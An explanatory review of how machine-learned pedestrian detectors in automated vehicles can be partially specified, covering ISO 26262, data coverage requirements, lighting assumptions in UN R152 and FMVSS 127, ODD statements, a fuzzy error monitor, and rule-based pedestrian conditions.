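# Partial specifications and data coverage requirements for machine-learned perception in automated driving

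## Why can nobody fully specify what a pedestrian detector must do?

A perception component is the software in an automated vehicle that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into information about the surroundings, such as the positions of pedestrians. Other software uses that information to steer and brake, so an error can be fatal. For most safety-critical software in a car, engineers write a specification of what the program must do and then check the program against it. Nobody has written a full specification for a pedestrian detector, and several of the researchers who have tried to fit perception into the car industry's safety standards doubt that anyone can. Engineers can specify assumptions about the scene, conditions on the output, and requirements for the training data, but how far these partial specifications can replace a full one remains an open question.

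### The detector as a function

Mathematically, a perception component is a function F: I → O from a set of inputs I to a set of outputs O. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) uses a simple example, Pedestrian: PixelArray → {yes, no}, which maps a camera image to "yes" if it shows a pedestrian and "no" otherwise. Detectors in real cars also output a box around each person, but the yes/no function is enough to show the difficulty of writing a full specification.

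A complete specification determines exactly one correct output for every permitted input. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, one line is enough: the output must contain the same numbers in ascending order. A partial specification is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that leaves the output open for some inputs. For example, "the output has as many numbers as the input" is a partial specification of sorting, and a program can satisfy it without sorting anything. Nobody has a comparable complete specification for pedestrian detection. Listing the correct answer for every possible image is also infeasible, because the number of possible 1920 by 1080 colour images, with 256 brightness levels in each of three colours, has about fifteen million digits.

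Developers therefore use supervised learning. They collect images, people label each one with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a general-purpose model, typically a neural network, until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The trained model produces an output for any image, but it has been fitted to only a finite number of them. Salay and Czarnecki observe that developers turned to learning from examples because perception is difficult to specify. That difficulty also makes it hard to show that the trained model is safe.

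### ISO 26262 and the V model

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which means avoiding harm from malfunctions in their electronics and software. The papers discussed below examine its first edition, published in November 2011. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, such as an emergency brake that activates on an open road. Engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each ("prevent unintended activation of the emergency brake"), and refine each goal step by step into safety requirements, which state what the system, and later its hardware and software, must do to meet the goal.

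Each hazard also receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The safety goal and every requirement derived from it inherit this level, which determines how rigorously engineers must work. At level C, for instance, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a failing system prioritises its most important functions. At level D it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy as well. Salay and Czarnecki point out that the standard's approach to software relies on this rigour in development and doesn't require engineers to measure an error rate and show that it is low enough.

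The order of work follows the V model. Engineers work down the left side of the V by writing increasingly detailed descriptions of the system, ending in code, and verifying each description against the one before it. They work up the right side by testing the code, then the assembled software, then the whole system, each against the description on the same level. An assessor can then trace any piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent. This works only if every description is complete enough for engineers to check the next one against it.

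A second standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, either because a sensor or an algorithm has reached its performance limit or because a driver has misused the system in a foreseeable way. Kästner (2025) writes in the *Safety* chapter of *Machine Learning in Production* that accidents often happen while each component works as specified, through unforeseen interactions or false assumptions. ISO 21448 was still a draft in 2018, and Salay and Czarnecki noted that it addressed performance limits in hazard analysis and vehicle tests but did not set requirements for the software process like those in ISO 26262.

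Designers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, light and traffic in which they intend the system to work. This leaves fewer situations for a specification to cover, but the list is still open-ended. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can define an ODD completely, since any line between relevant and irrelevant surroundings leaves out something that can physically happen. For example, cyclists are not allowed on motorways, but a car may still meet one there.

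### Models with known errors

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, describes where driver assistance breaks the V model's chain. It starts with two older functions, anti-lock braking (ABS) and electronic stability control (ESP), which rely on physical models of the vehicle's own motion. The engineers consider those models complete enough to derive a full technical specification and to show that the design contains no unsafe behaviour.

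A system that reacts to its surroundings has to estimate where objects are, interpret what they are and predict what they will do. Each step needs assumptions that designers know are false in some situations. For example, an emergency braking system that relied only on the physical limits of vehicle motion could not establish that a collision was unavoidable until several hundred milliseconds before it happened. To brake early enough to be of much use, the system needs assumptions about reaction times, tyres and the behaviour of other drivers.

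Spanfelner and colleagues use the term "deductive model" for the knowledge that lets engineers derive a specification from a safety goal. Such a model can be wrong even in a mature product. Airbag designers translate "accident" into "acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction". In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole had produced the same acceleration, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. No programming error caused the misfire. A complete specification, correctly implemented, can therefore still violate a safety goal. But the airbag's designers had their model before they began, so they could study in advance which accelerations are ambiguous, and the ambiguous range is small.

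For object recognition, no deductive model exists beforehand. Developers have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of classified driving, which cover a very small part of all possible situations. They choose a general class of functions and tune its parameters on the samples, and only this tuning produces the deductive model. The paper illustrates the danger with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. The line fits those points well, but no choice of parameters can turn it into a sine curve.

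This leaves a gap in the V-model. The safety goals above the gap concern emergency braking or pedestrians, while the learning method below it would be the same for any other task. Engineers can verify everything below the gap, for example that each artificial neuron computes what it should, and still be unable to conclude anything about the safety goals. Because the sample data are the only specification, any implementation that handles them correctly counts as correct.

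As a remedy, Spanfelner and colleagues propose to measure the residual risk and accept it if it is small enough, much as ISO 26262 already does with random hardware failures. They sketch the procedure for a video-based system in which a falsely detected object could trigger a dangerous reaction:

- Engineers identify the factors that disturb recognition with the particular sensor.
- They build a test suite from combinations of these factors, with test durations that reflect how often each occurs, and leave out combinations rare enough to neglect.
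- The tests yield a rate of false detections. Statistical models of the remaining signal processing turn this into an estimate, with a confidence level, of how often the whole system would violate the safety goal.
- The manufacturer compares the estimate with a rate of violations fixed as acceptable in advance, and monitors the vehicles after release.

The paper holds that nobody can sensibly evaluate a recognition algorithm in general, so a third party would assess the testing process. Standard test suites would have to come later, because the sensors were too new and too much of the technology was proprietary.

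This is a real change of method because it makes some test failures acceptable, but it only partly solves the original problem. The test suite is only as good as its list of disturbing factors, and the paper concedes that nobody can rigorously prove such a list complete. It also reports no trial of the procedure. Its broadest claim, that no future sensor or computer will remove these weaknesses, rests on examples. A radar that cannot measure height may mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car, but a better sensor would fix that. Spanfelner's team answer with the dummy cars used in development, which look like vehicles to the sensor but do no damage in a collision. The reply has some force, since developers can always build a dummy to match the sensor.

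### Why the category resists rules

Spanfelner argues that there are too many situations to describe. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add that the category "pedestrian" is itself hard to define. Vehicles move in a human world and must recognise human categories, which people do not seem to hold as definitions. Salay and colleagues cite the psychologists Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), who compared theories that people categorise by rules with theories that people compare new cases with remembered examples. They conclude that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples must supply the rest. Any human driver would regard a person in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind a parked van as a pedestrian, but most short descriptions of a pedestrian would not cover that person.

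The category of pedestrians also changes over time. Marko and colleagues mention e-scooters and the face masks of the Covid-19 pandemic, either of which can make an existing description of people in traffic incomplete. They ask when a list of relevant objects (cars, bicycles, pedestrians, wheelchairs and so on) would be long enough, and have no answer. They note that control software usually does have a precise mathematical statement of what it must achieve. For perception, the best they can offer is that the component should detect all and only the elements that affect control decisions, and they do not see how to express that in a formal language. They illustrate the stakes with the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which failed to identify a bicycle as an imminent collision until just before impact.

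This evidence does not prove that a complete specification is impossible. Salay and colleagues write only that such functions "may be inherently unspecifiable", and one citation from the psychology of categorisation is thin support for a claim about all possible definitions. But development teams do not have a complete specification when they have to build and approve a detector, and that is enough to cause the problem. More recent work supports this. Kästner writes in 2025 that learned models lack meaningful functional specifications and that developers may be unable to say what correctness means for these models. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that driving perception needs a separate kind of requirement to tell people how to annotate the images.

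### Why a training set is not a specification

A natural reply is that the labelled images are the specification. On this view, if enough people have marked enough pedestrians, the data define "pedestrian", and the developer only has to train a model that matches the labels.

Labelled images alone cannot determine what a detector should do on unlabelled ones. Suppose there are only ten possible images and six have labels. Sixteen different yes/no functions agree with all six labels, because each of the four remaining images can go either way and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. One of these functions outputs "no" for every unlabelled image. In general, M unlabelled images leave 2 to the power of M functions that fit the labels, and for real cameras M is nearly as large as the total number of possible images, which has fifteen million digits. The learning method does pick one of these functions, often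 a good one, but the labels alone give no reason to prefer it. A rule that settles one of the four open images would reduce the sixteen functions to eight without any new label, and a rule about real images can settle an unlimited number of them at once. Salay and Czarnecki consider a specification valuable for safety because it constrains a potentially infinite set of input-output pairs, whereas a training set contains only its own members.

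Training cannot count as verification. It fits a model to its training set as closely as the model and the algorithm allow, so agreement with that set is not an independent check. Salay and Czarnecki list further problems with relying on data. A model may overfit by learning incidental details of the training images or of the place where they were recorded. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a perfectly representative sample contains few of them. Traffic also changes after the recording ends. Held-out test images, which the training algorithm never uses, help against overfitting, but they too are a finite sample that may not resemble what the car will encounter.

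### How much of the standard remains usable

The lack of a specification has a cost that Salay and Czarnecki tried to put in numbers. They went through the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 and judged, for each, whether engineers could still use it under a given handicap. For integrity level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of the given type. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if not. R(m, a) is the weight of the method at that level: 1 if the standard recommends it, 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose a level calls for three methods, two of them highly recommended and one recommended, and the handicap rules out one of the highly recommended ones. The score is then (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. The published figures are averages over the four levels, which hardly differ from each other.

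| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but a model nobody can interpret | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, engineers lose about half of the testing methods and about half of the verification methods, even if they can read the inside of the model. The rest remain usable because people can inspect an interpretable model directly. Every reviewer knows what a pedestrian is, so a reviewer may spot a mistake in the model's logic without a written requirement. If engineers have a specification but the model is opaque, they lose three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs.

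A neural network for pedestrian detection lacks a specification and is not interpretable, but the table has only separate rows for these two problems. A method that works when both problems are present must also work when only one is, so the combined score cannot exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

C(m) is the authors' own yes-or-no judgement, and the score counts recommended methods without considering how many faults each would find, so a score of 0.50 does not mean half the safety. Not every lost method matters, either. In their earlier analysis, Salay and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning, but many of these concern writing code. One is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which is irrelevant to a neural network because it has no variable names. Losing methods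 for lack of a specification is more serious, because engineers would use those methods to check whether the output is right.

### Detecting obstacles instead

If the word "pedestrian" makes the requirement hard to specify, one option is to avoid the word. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate at the start of development, before any model is trained. The team must assess whether the safety requirement needs machine learning, and if a conventionally programmed component can meet it acceptably, the team must use one.

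Their example compares two requirements. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be fully specified, because nobody knows the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" could be, because a suitable combination of sensors, such as lidar and radar, with ordinary signal processing can detect a solid object without identifying it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a component that reports all obstacles also reports all pedestrians. In that sense the obstacle requirement is stronger, yet it is easier to write. It is enough if a planner only needs to avoid hitting people. Where one component has to meet both requirements, the team can separate out obstacle detection, program it, and use machine learning only for classification.

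The stronger requirement is too crude once the vehicle must treat pedestrians differently from other things. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person. They also describe a more common case, in which a planner should expect a pedestrian to move unpredictably and leave more room, but can be less cautious around an object that only obeys simple physical laws. A car that treated every post and litter bin as a possible pedestrian would move slowly through a town.

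"Obstacle" may also be less specifiable than the example suggests. Spanfelner and colleagues treat it as one more concept that engineers must translate into sensor terms, and their drinks can and gully cover are cases where that translation fails. The obstacle requirement is stronger only with regard to missed pedestrians. It does not prevent needless braking, which is itself a hazard when another car follows close behind. A component that reported an obstacle everywhere would never miss a pedestrian but would be unusable. The gate therefore reduces some of the reliance on machine learning, most clearly in short-range collision avoidance, but a component that can tell people from things is still needed.

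### A two-part requirement in place of a complete one

For functions that will still be implemented with machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki rewrite clauses of ISO 26262. The standard requires software safety requirements for every function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement, and a specification of each software unit that is detailed enough to implement. No team can specify pedestrian detection in that much detail. The rewritten clauses instead require the strongest partial specification of behaviour that the team can write, and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. Together, these must prevent violations of the higher-level safety requirement.

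The strongest partial specification is the one that leaves the least for machine learning to define. In the toy world above, it is the one that rules out the most wrong functions before training starts. It may contain preconditions and postconditions, rules about what is or is not a pedestrian, and changes to the image that must not affect the detector's output. The duty to provide such a specification applies only to outputs that matter for safety. If a detector outputs a box around each object and a label for its class, and only the box can affect safety, the team need not develop the labelling with the same rigour.

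The data set requirements must ensure that the data sufficiently cover the input domain and that inputs on which an error would be more dangerous are better represented, so that the error rate falls for those inputs. Salay and colleagues had already suggested in 2017 that coverage could serve as a surrogate for completeness, as it does in ordinary software testing, where testers don't run every possible input either. At high integrity levels, they thought it unlikely that more or better data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough, because the space of possible inputs grows too fast with the number of things that can vary. They also wanted fault-tolerant designs around the component.

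Salay and Czarnecki's proposal is stricter about errors than that of Spanfelner's team, who would tolerate failed tests up to an agreed rate. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failure on a known input as serious, whatever the integrity level, because programmers can in principle remove all errors on such inputs. Learned detectors nearly always fail on some test images, so a team that followed this reading would have to examine each failure individually. Salay and Czarnecki also ask for an analysis of why a test passed or failed, which is hard with a model nobody can interpret.

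The verification clause also changes. In the original, engineers check the software safety requirements for consistency with the technical safety requirements, the system design and the hardware interface. Salay and Czarnecki add a fourth item, "adequate coverage of the input domain of the software", explicitly to compensate for accepting an incomplete specification. This requirement applies to the rules and the data jointly, so a team can rely on data for inputs that no rule covers. Their 2018 wording sets no threshold for adequate coverage, and ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came only years later.

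## What may a component assume about light and weather?

A team writing the strongest partial specification it can will usually start with an assumption about the surroundings, because training cannot make a camera detect a person who isn't visible in its images. Assumptions about light are the easiest to quantify, and regulators have already quantified them for automatic emergency braking.

### The precondition-postcondition form

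Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions, pre and post, on a function F. The function satisfies the specification if

for all inputs I: I ⊨ pre ⇒ (I, F(I)) ⊨ post

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". For every input that meets the precondition, the input and its output together must meet the postcondition. When an input fails the precondition, the implication holds whatever F outputs, so the specification requires nothing there. For every input that meets it, at least one output must be acceptable, or no program could comply.

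A team can therefore make any specification easier to satisfy by shrinking its precondition. In the toy world of ten images, a precondition that admits only six daylight images lets 16 functions pass, just as six labels did. One that admits no images lets all 1,024 functions pass.

The formula needs a small extension to cover light, because the input I is an array of pixels and the amount of light is a property of the street. Cameras adjust their exposure, so a dim street and a bright one can produce images of similar brightness. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) defines an observation as a pair Ω = (o, x), where x is the image and o lists the conditions under which the camera took it. An assumption about light is then a condition on o. The detector receives only x, so something else in the car has to establish o.

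### An illumination assumption in numbers

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, measured in lux. Full sunlight gives roughly 100,000 lux, an office about 500, a lit street about 10 and a full moon less than 1. To turn "works in daylight" into something an engineer can check, the team has to choose the quantities, their ranges and the place of measurement. With limits borrowed from the American test conditions described below, the assumption could read:

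- The illuminance on the road surface, without the vehicle's own lights, is at least 2,000 lux.
- The sun is not in a low position close to the line of travel, which means less than 15 degrees above the horizon and less than 25 degrees to the side of that line, ahead or behind.
- The headlamps may be in any setting.
- There is no rain, snow or fog, and nothing covers the camera.

In symbols, the first two lines are E ≥ 2,000 and not (h < 15° and a < 25°), where E is the illuminance, h the height of the sun and a its horizontal angle from the line of travel. The postcondition might be that the detector reports every pedestrian on the road within 40 metres.

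The second line depends on the vehicle's heading as well as the time of day. A car driving west towards a sun 10 degrees above the horizon violates the assumption. If the car turns north, it meets the assumption again, although the illuminance on the road has not changed. The headlamp line causes no problems by day, but a night version would have to specify the beam, because the beam largely determines how far ahead the camera can see.

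The team must also decide what the vehicle does when the assumption fails. A car with a human driver can warn the driver and leave the braking to them. A driverless car has to stop or slow to a speed at which its other sensors suffice. A route planner has an hour's notice of dusk but may have only a few seconds' notice of a tunnel. If the team leaves out this decision, the car will still rely on the detector in conditions where the specification requires nothing of it.

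### Light levels in two braking rules

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets the conditions for approving emergency braking in cars and light vans. It applies to vehicles that have such a system and lets each country decide whether to require one. The American counterpart is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, published in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. Both rules apply to the whole vehicle, so their light conditions also apply to the detector.

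| | UN R152, 2020 text | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, by day | At least 2,000 lux | At least 2,000 lux |
| Pedestrian ahead, in the dark | No braking figures | At most 0.2 lux, with low beams and separately with high beams |
| Car ahead | At least 1,000 lux | At least 2,000 lux |
| Road and weather | Dry road | Dry road, no precipitation, fog or smoke |
| Outside these conditions | The system must not deactivate or drastically change its control strategy | No braking performance required |

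Under the UN text, a car travelling at 30 km/h in light of 2,000 lux or more must stop before it touches a pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h. From 60 km/h, it may still hit the pedestrian at 45 km/h. These figures no longer apply in poorer light, but the last row of the table does. The regulation thus combines two specifications, one with a demanding postcondition under a narrow assumption and one with a weaker postcondition under a much wider assumption. Engineers can specify a detector in the same way, so that it still has a requirement to meet outside the narrow range.

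FMVSS No. 127 sets test conditions for daylight and near-darkness, but none between its limits of 2,000 and 0.2 lux, a ten-thousandfold range that includes dusk, most street lighting and many tunnels. A system that copes with both daylight and near-darkness can plausibly cope with the overall amounts of light in between. That inference is weaker for a street at dusk, where oncoming headlamps, shop windows and unlit pavements appear in the same image, and the tests would not reveal a failure there.

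Neither rule is settled. The UN text has changed since 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* dates its 02 series of amendments to 30 September 2021, and the consolidated Spanish edition, the United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments up to a supplement in force since 24 September 2023. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2022) would have let testing bodies verify that a system does not switch off or change unreasonably outside the listed conditions. In September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), Germany asked the responsible UN working party to take up emergency braking for pedestrians at night. The test protocol of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, already has a separate annex on low light.

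The American rule on automatic emergency braking dates from May 2024 and gives large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031. The proposal is open to public comment, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the delay as decided. The agency cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, which Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify their cars and so be barred from selling them. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.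 Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* notes that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

### Darkness as an excuse or as a defect

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on an unlit road at 0.1 lux. This does not violate the braking figures of the 2020 UN text, which apply only from 2,000 lux, but the same failure in a test under FMVSS No. 127 means that the car does not comply. Anyone who specifies a detector faces the same choice as the regulators. They can assume enough light, so that a miss in the dark is the fault of whoever relied on the detector there, or they can require the detector to tolerate darkness, so that the miss is a defect in the detector. Salay and Czarnecki take the second view when they list lighting level and snow among the changes that should not affect a classifier's output.

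A specification can justify an assumption about light when images would otherwise contain too little information. If a pedestrian's clothing and the background produce the same pixel values, no detector can separate them, and a requirement to do so cannot be met. But most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, so a specification that starts at 2,000 lux excludes the conditions in which the detector is most needed. It also gives the developer no reason to improve performance in the dark. A workable test is to ask a person to find the pedestrian in the recorded image. If they can, the information is there and the detector should use it. If not, the team needs a better camera, another sensor or an assumption. In practice, a specification will use an assumption to set the outer limits of light and a tolerance requirement within them.

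A narrower assumption limits what the vehicle can do. A car that may use its pedestrian detector only above 2,000 lux cannot use it at night, at dusk, in tunnels or under heavy cloud on a winter afternoon. The car must also detect each time that it has left the permitted range. If it spends 10 per cent of its driving time outside that range, and its check misses 2 per cent of that time, it relies on a detector with no specified behaviour for about seven seconds in every hour. The detector's specification does not include this risk, because the risk comes from errors in the check.

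### Light and weather in an ODD statement

ISO 34503, published in 2023, is the international standard for describing an operational design domain. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Environmental conditions include weather (wind, rain and snow), particulates (fog, dust and smoke) and illumination (day, night, cloud cover and artificial light such as street lamps).

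Salvi and colleagues give a short example of an ODD statement that follows the standard. The first lines include clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, city streets and highways, and daytime, dawn or dusk, and night. Rain and fog are not listed, so they are outside the ODD. Further lines add conditional exclusions, one of which excludes clear nights on city streets when the image has a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12.

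A statement of this kind is easy to read and, unlike a list of separate limits, can express combinations. For example, it can allow both night and city streets but exclude some nights on city streets. It is less exact than it looks, because "daytime" is a label that somebody attached to an image without a defined lux value. The exclusion also names one point in a three-dimensional space without specifying how close an image must be to that point to be excluded. The mode of the standard that Salvi and colleagues use also requires the developer to provide a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves the ODD.

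### Scenes that a single reading does not describe

FMVSS No. 127 specifies ambient light as measured on the test surface. That is enough on a test track, where the light is much the same along the whole course, but it may not be on a road. When a car approaches a tunnel in full sun, the light at the car can be 50,000 lux while a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, just inside the entrance, is in 50 lux. An assumption about ambient light can then hold at the car but not at the pedestrian, and a camera exposed for the sunlight will show the entrance as a black patch. With backlight, plenty of light reaches the road, but the side of the pedestrian that faces the camera is dark. On a wet road at night, lamps appear twice, directly and as reflections.

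The best answer is to add quantities until the description is adequate. The American sun-angle limits do this for backlight. A team could also state the illuminance at the pedestrian, or the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of the road ahead. Or it could set limits on the image instead of the street, as Salvi and colleagues do with brightness, contrast and clearness. Image measurements are closer to what affects a detector, and the car can always take them. But nobody can plan a route or an operating timetable around them, because no forecast gives tomorrow's image contrast. A longer list can also still omit conditions that matter. For example, truckers quoted by Land Line describe emergency brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass, in light that any lux limit would accept. These are anecdotes about heavy lorries, but the American test conditions for cars rule out overhead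 structures along the route, so those tests would not expose the problem either.

Conditions also change gradually. A detector works about as well at 1,999 lux as at 2,001, yet a specification with a 2,000-lux limit stops applying between the two. Engineers have two standard remedies. They can use two thresholds, so that the car stops relying on the detector when light falls below 2,000 lux and resumes only when it reaches 3,000, which prevents rapid switching under broken cloud. They can also grade the postcondition, for instance by requiring detection at 40 metres in daylight and 25 metres at dusk, and make the car drive more slowly as the light fades.

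Fuzzy logic offers a third remedy, in which a condition belongs to a class to some degree between 0 and 1. Salvi and colleagues use the formula

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where p is a typical example of the class, which they call its prototype, ‖o − p‖ is the distance of the present conditions from it, and σ² measures how widely the class is spread. The degree is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at a distance of 3σ, and it never quite reaches zero. This describes twilight better than a threshold does. But a car either relies on its detector or does not, so somebody still has to choose the degree at which it stops.

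### Checking the assumption from inside the car

A camera is the obvious instrument for judging light and weather, but bad light and weather also impair it. Glare that washes out the image may also ruin the estimate of image quality. Both rules address part of this problem. The UN text requires a warning when the system detects that a sensor is blind or misaligned. FMVSS No. 127 requires the system to detect degradation caused by obstructed sensors, and to notify the driver if it adjusts its performance so far that it would no longer meet the requirements.

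A car can avoid much of the circularity by using sources that do not depend on the camera. It can calculate the height and direction of the sun from its clock, position and heading. A map shows tunnels before the car reaches them, a light sensor behind the windscreen measures brightness directly, and the wipers indicate rain. None of these sources can detect a puddle reflecting a street lamp into the lens, so some failures will remain that only the image can reveal. A team can limit these by having the car assume that the condition does not hold whenever the camera and the independent sources disagree, though this makes the function available less often. Monitors that examine the detector's output can catch some of the remaining failures.

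### A monitor learned from a detector's misses

Salvi and colleagues learned limits from a detector's errors, whereas the limits described so far came from people. They ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on the 10,000 evaluation images of BDD100k, a public collection of driving scenes. After discarding images with undefined labels, they had 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. For each image they recorded eight conditions (weather, scene, time of day, blur, low contrast, and the three numerical measurements already mentioned) and whether the detector had missed an object.

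The algorithm processes one image at a time. It predicts from the conditions whether the detector will make an error, compares the prediction with what happened, and then learns from the case. If the conditions resemble an existing group, the algorithm adjusts that group; otherwise, it starts a new one. It merges or deletes groups that contribute little. Each group has a prototype and a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, then expect this behaviour". An actual image illustrates each prototype, so an engineer can look at the image and question the rule.

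Training produced ten groups, two of which were unreliable under the rules. One contained dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of the city on overcast days. Snowy days and dawn or dusk counted as reliable. A lux limit would have produced almost the reverse. However, the amount of light may not be the cause, because an image counts as an error if the detector misses any object in it, and city streets in daytime tend to be full of cars. The exclusions in the ODD statement above come from the two unreliable groups.

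Salvi and colleagues then used the eight remaining groups in a safety argument about a stopped car ahead. They estimate a hazardous-miss rate of 0.23 per frame and assume one stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous misses per frame overall, or one about every three and a quarter minutes. The figure is deliberately pessimistic because it counts each missed frame as a crash, whereas a crash in their scenario takes 14 consecutive misses. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But consecutive frames share the same light, so their misses are not independent, and the true rate lies between these extremes. The paper leaves a safety expert to decide what rate is acceptable.

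A second experiment used the learned rules as a run-time monitor, which raises an alarm when it predicts an error. The team compared it with three common classifiers and a monitor that raised alarms at random. All figures in the table are shares of the validation images.

| Monitor | Any miss: caught | Any miss: needless alarms | Hazardous miss: caught | Hazardous miss: not caught | Hazardous miss: needless alarms |
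|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.43 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.03 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do while keeping the function available. The figures support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the detector without cause, but it caught the fewest misses overall and none of the hazardous ones. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have caught as many hazardous misses without any needless interruptions. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised a needless alarm on 77 per cent of images.

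Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the ODD, which already confines the detector to conditions where it works reliably and so leaves a monitor little to catch. That explanation is reasonable for hazardous misses, since the validation images contained only about a dozen, too few to rank five monitors. It is not convincing for misses in general, because the fuzzy monitor's results imply that the detector missed something in about 41 per cent of the images. The detector is the same for every monitor, so caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total. But the published totals for misses of any kind range from 0.40 to 0.47, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images.

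About 87 per cent of the validation images fell inside the learned ODD. Salvi and colleagues sorted the images using the data set's own labels for weather, scene and time of day, which people had assigned. On the road, the car would have to determine the weather and time of day itself. They also assumed that a separate monitor would detect when a vehicle leaves the ODD, but they did not build one.

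## What can rules say about what counts as a pedestrian?

Assumptions about light or weather restrict the conditions under which a specification applies. Within those conditions, the detector still has to distinguish pedestrians from everything else. A team can constrain that decision with rules about what counts as a pedestrian, but those rules can settle only the clear cases.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

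Salay and Czarnecki define two kinds of condition for a classifier F that outputs "yes" or "no" for every input. A condition is sufficient if meeting it is enough to put an input in the class, and necessary if every input in the class meets it:

- Sufficient: I ⊨ C_suf ⇒ F(I) = yes
- Necessary: F(I) = yes ⇒ I ⊨ C_nec

The necessary condition is most useful in reverse: if an input fails C_nec, F must output "no".

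Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all suitably connected. Many pedestrians, such as wheelchair users and people with one arm, do not meet it. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet, which dogs and litter bins also meet. Both conditions apply to a picture of one object, so a detector that searches a whole street scene would have to check them for each candidate object.

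Suppose a camera records 1,000 objects, of which 200 meet the sufficient condition and 300 fail the necessary one. The specification requires the label "pedestrian" for the 200 and "not a pedestrian" for the 300. The other 500 are open, meaning either label is allowed, so 2^500 labellings comply. Without the rules, all 2^1000 labellings would comply. If the team adds a sufficient condition for people seated in wheelchairs, and 50 of the open objects meet it, 2^450 labellings remain. If the necessary and sufficient conditions coincided, no object would be open and the specification would be complete.

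The rules settle half of the objects, but that figure overstates what they achieve, because a trained detector would probably get these objects right anyway. They are people standing in full view and things like buses and houses. The rules don't settle how to classify people who are sitting, bending or partly hidden, or the bins and posts that a detector might mistake for them.

The conditions must also be compatible with each other. A 3-metre bronze statue of a standing man has a head, a torso and all its limbs, so the sufficient condition requires the answer "yes", while the height limit requires "no". No function can output both, so none can satisfy the specification. Adding "living person" to the sufficient condition would resolve this conflict, but it is harder for software to check whether a figure in an image is alive than whether it has two arms.

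### Does the height limit hold?

In 2017, Salay and colleagues gave 9 feet (2.74 metres) as an example of a height limit that could filter out false detections. The 2018 version uses 8 feet (2.44 metres). Robert Wadlow, usually cited as the tallest person on record, measured 2.72 metres. He would exceed the 8-foot limit but, without shoes, would be about 2 centimetres under the 9-foot limit.

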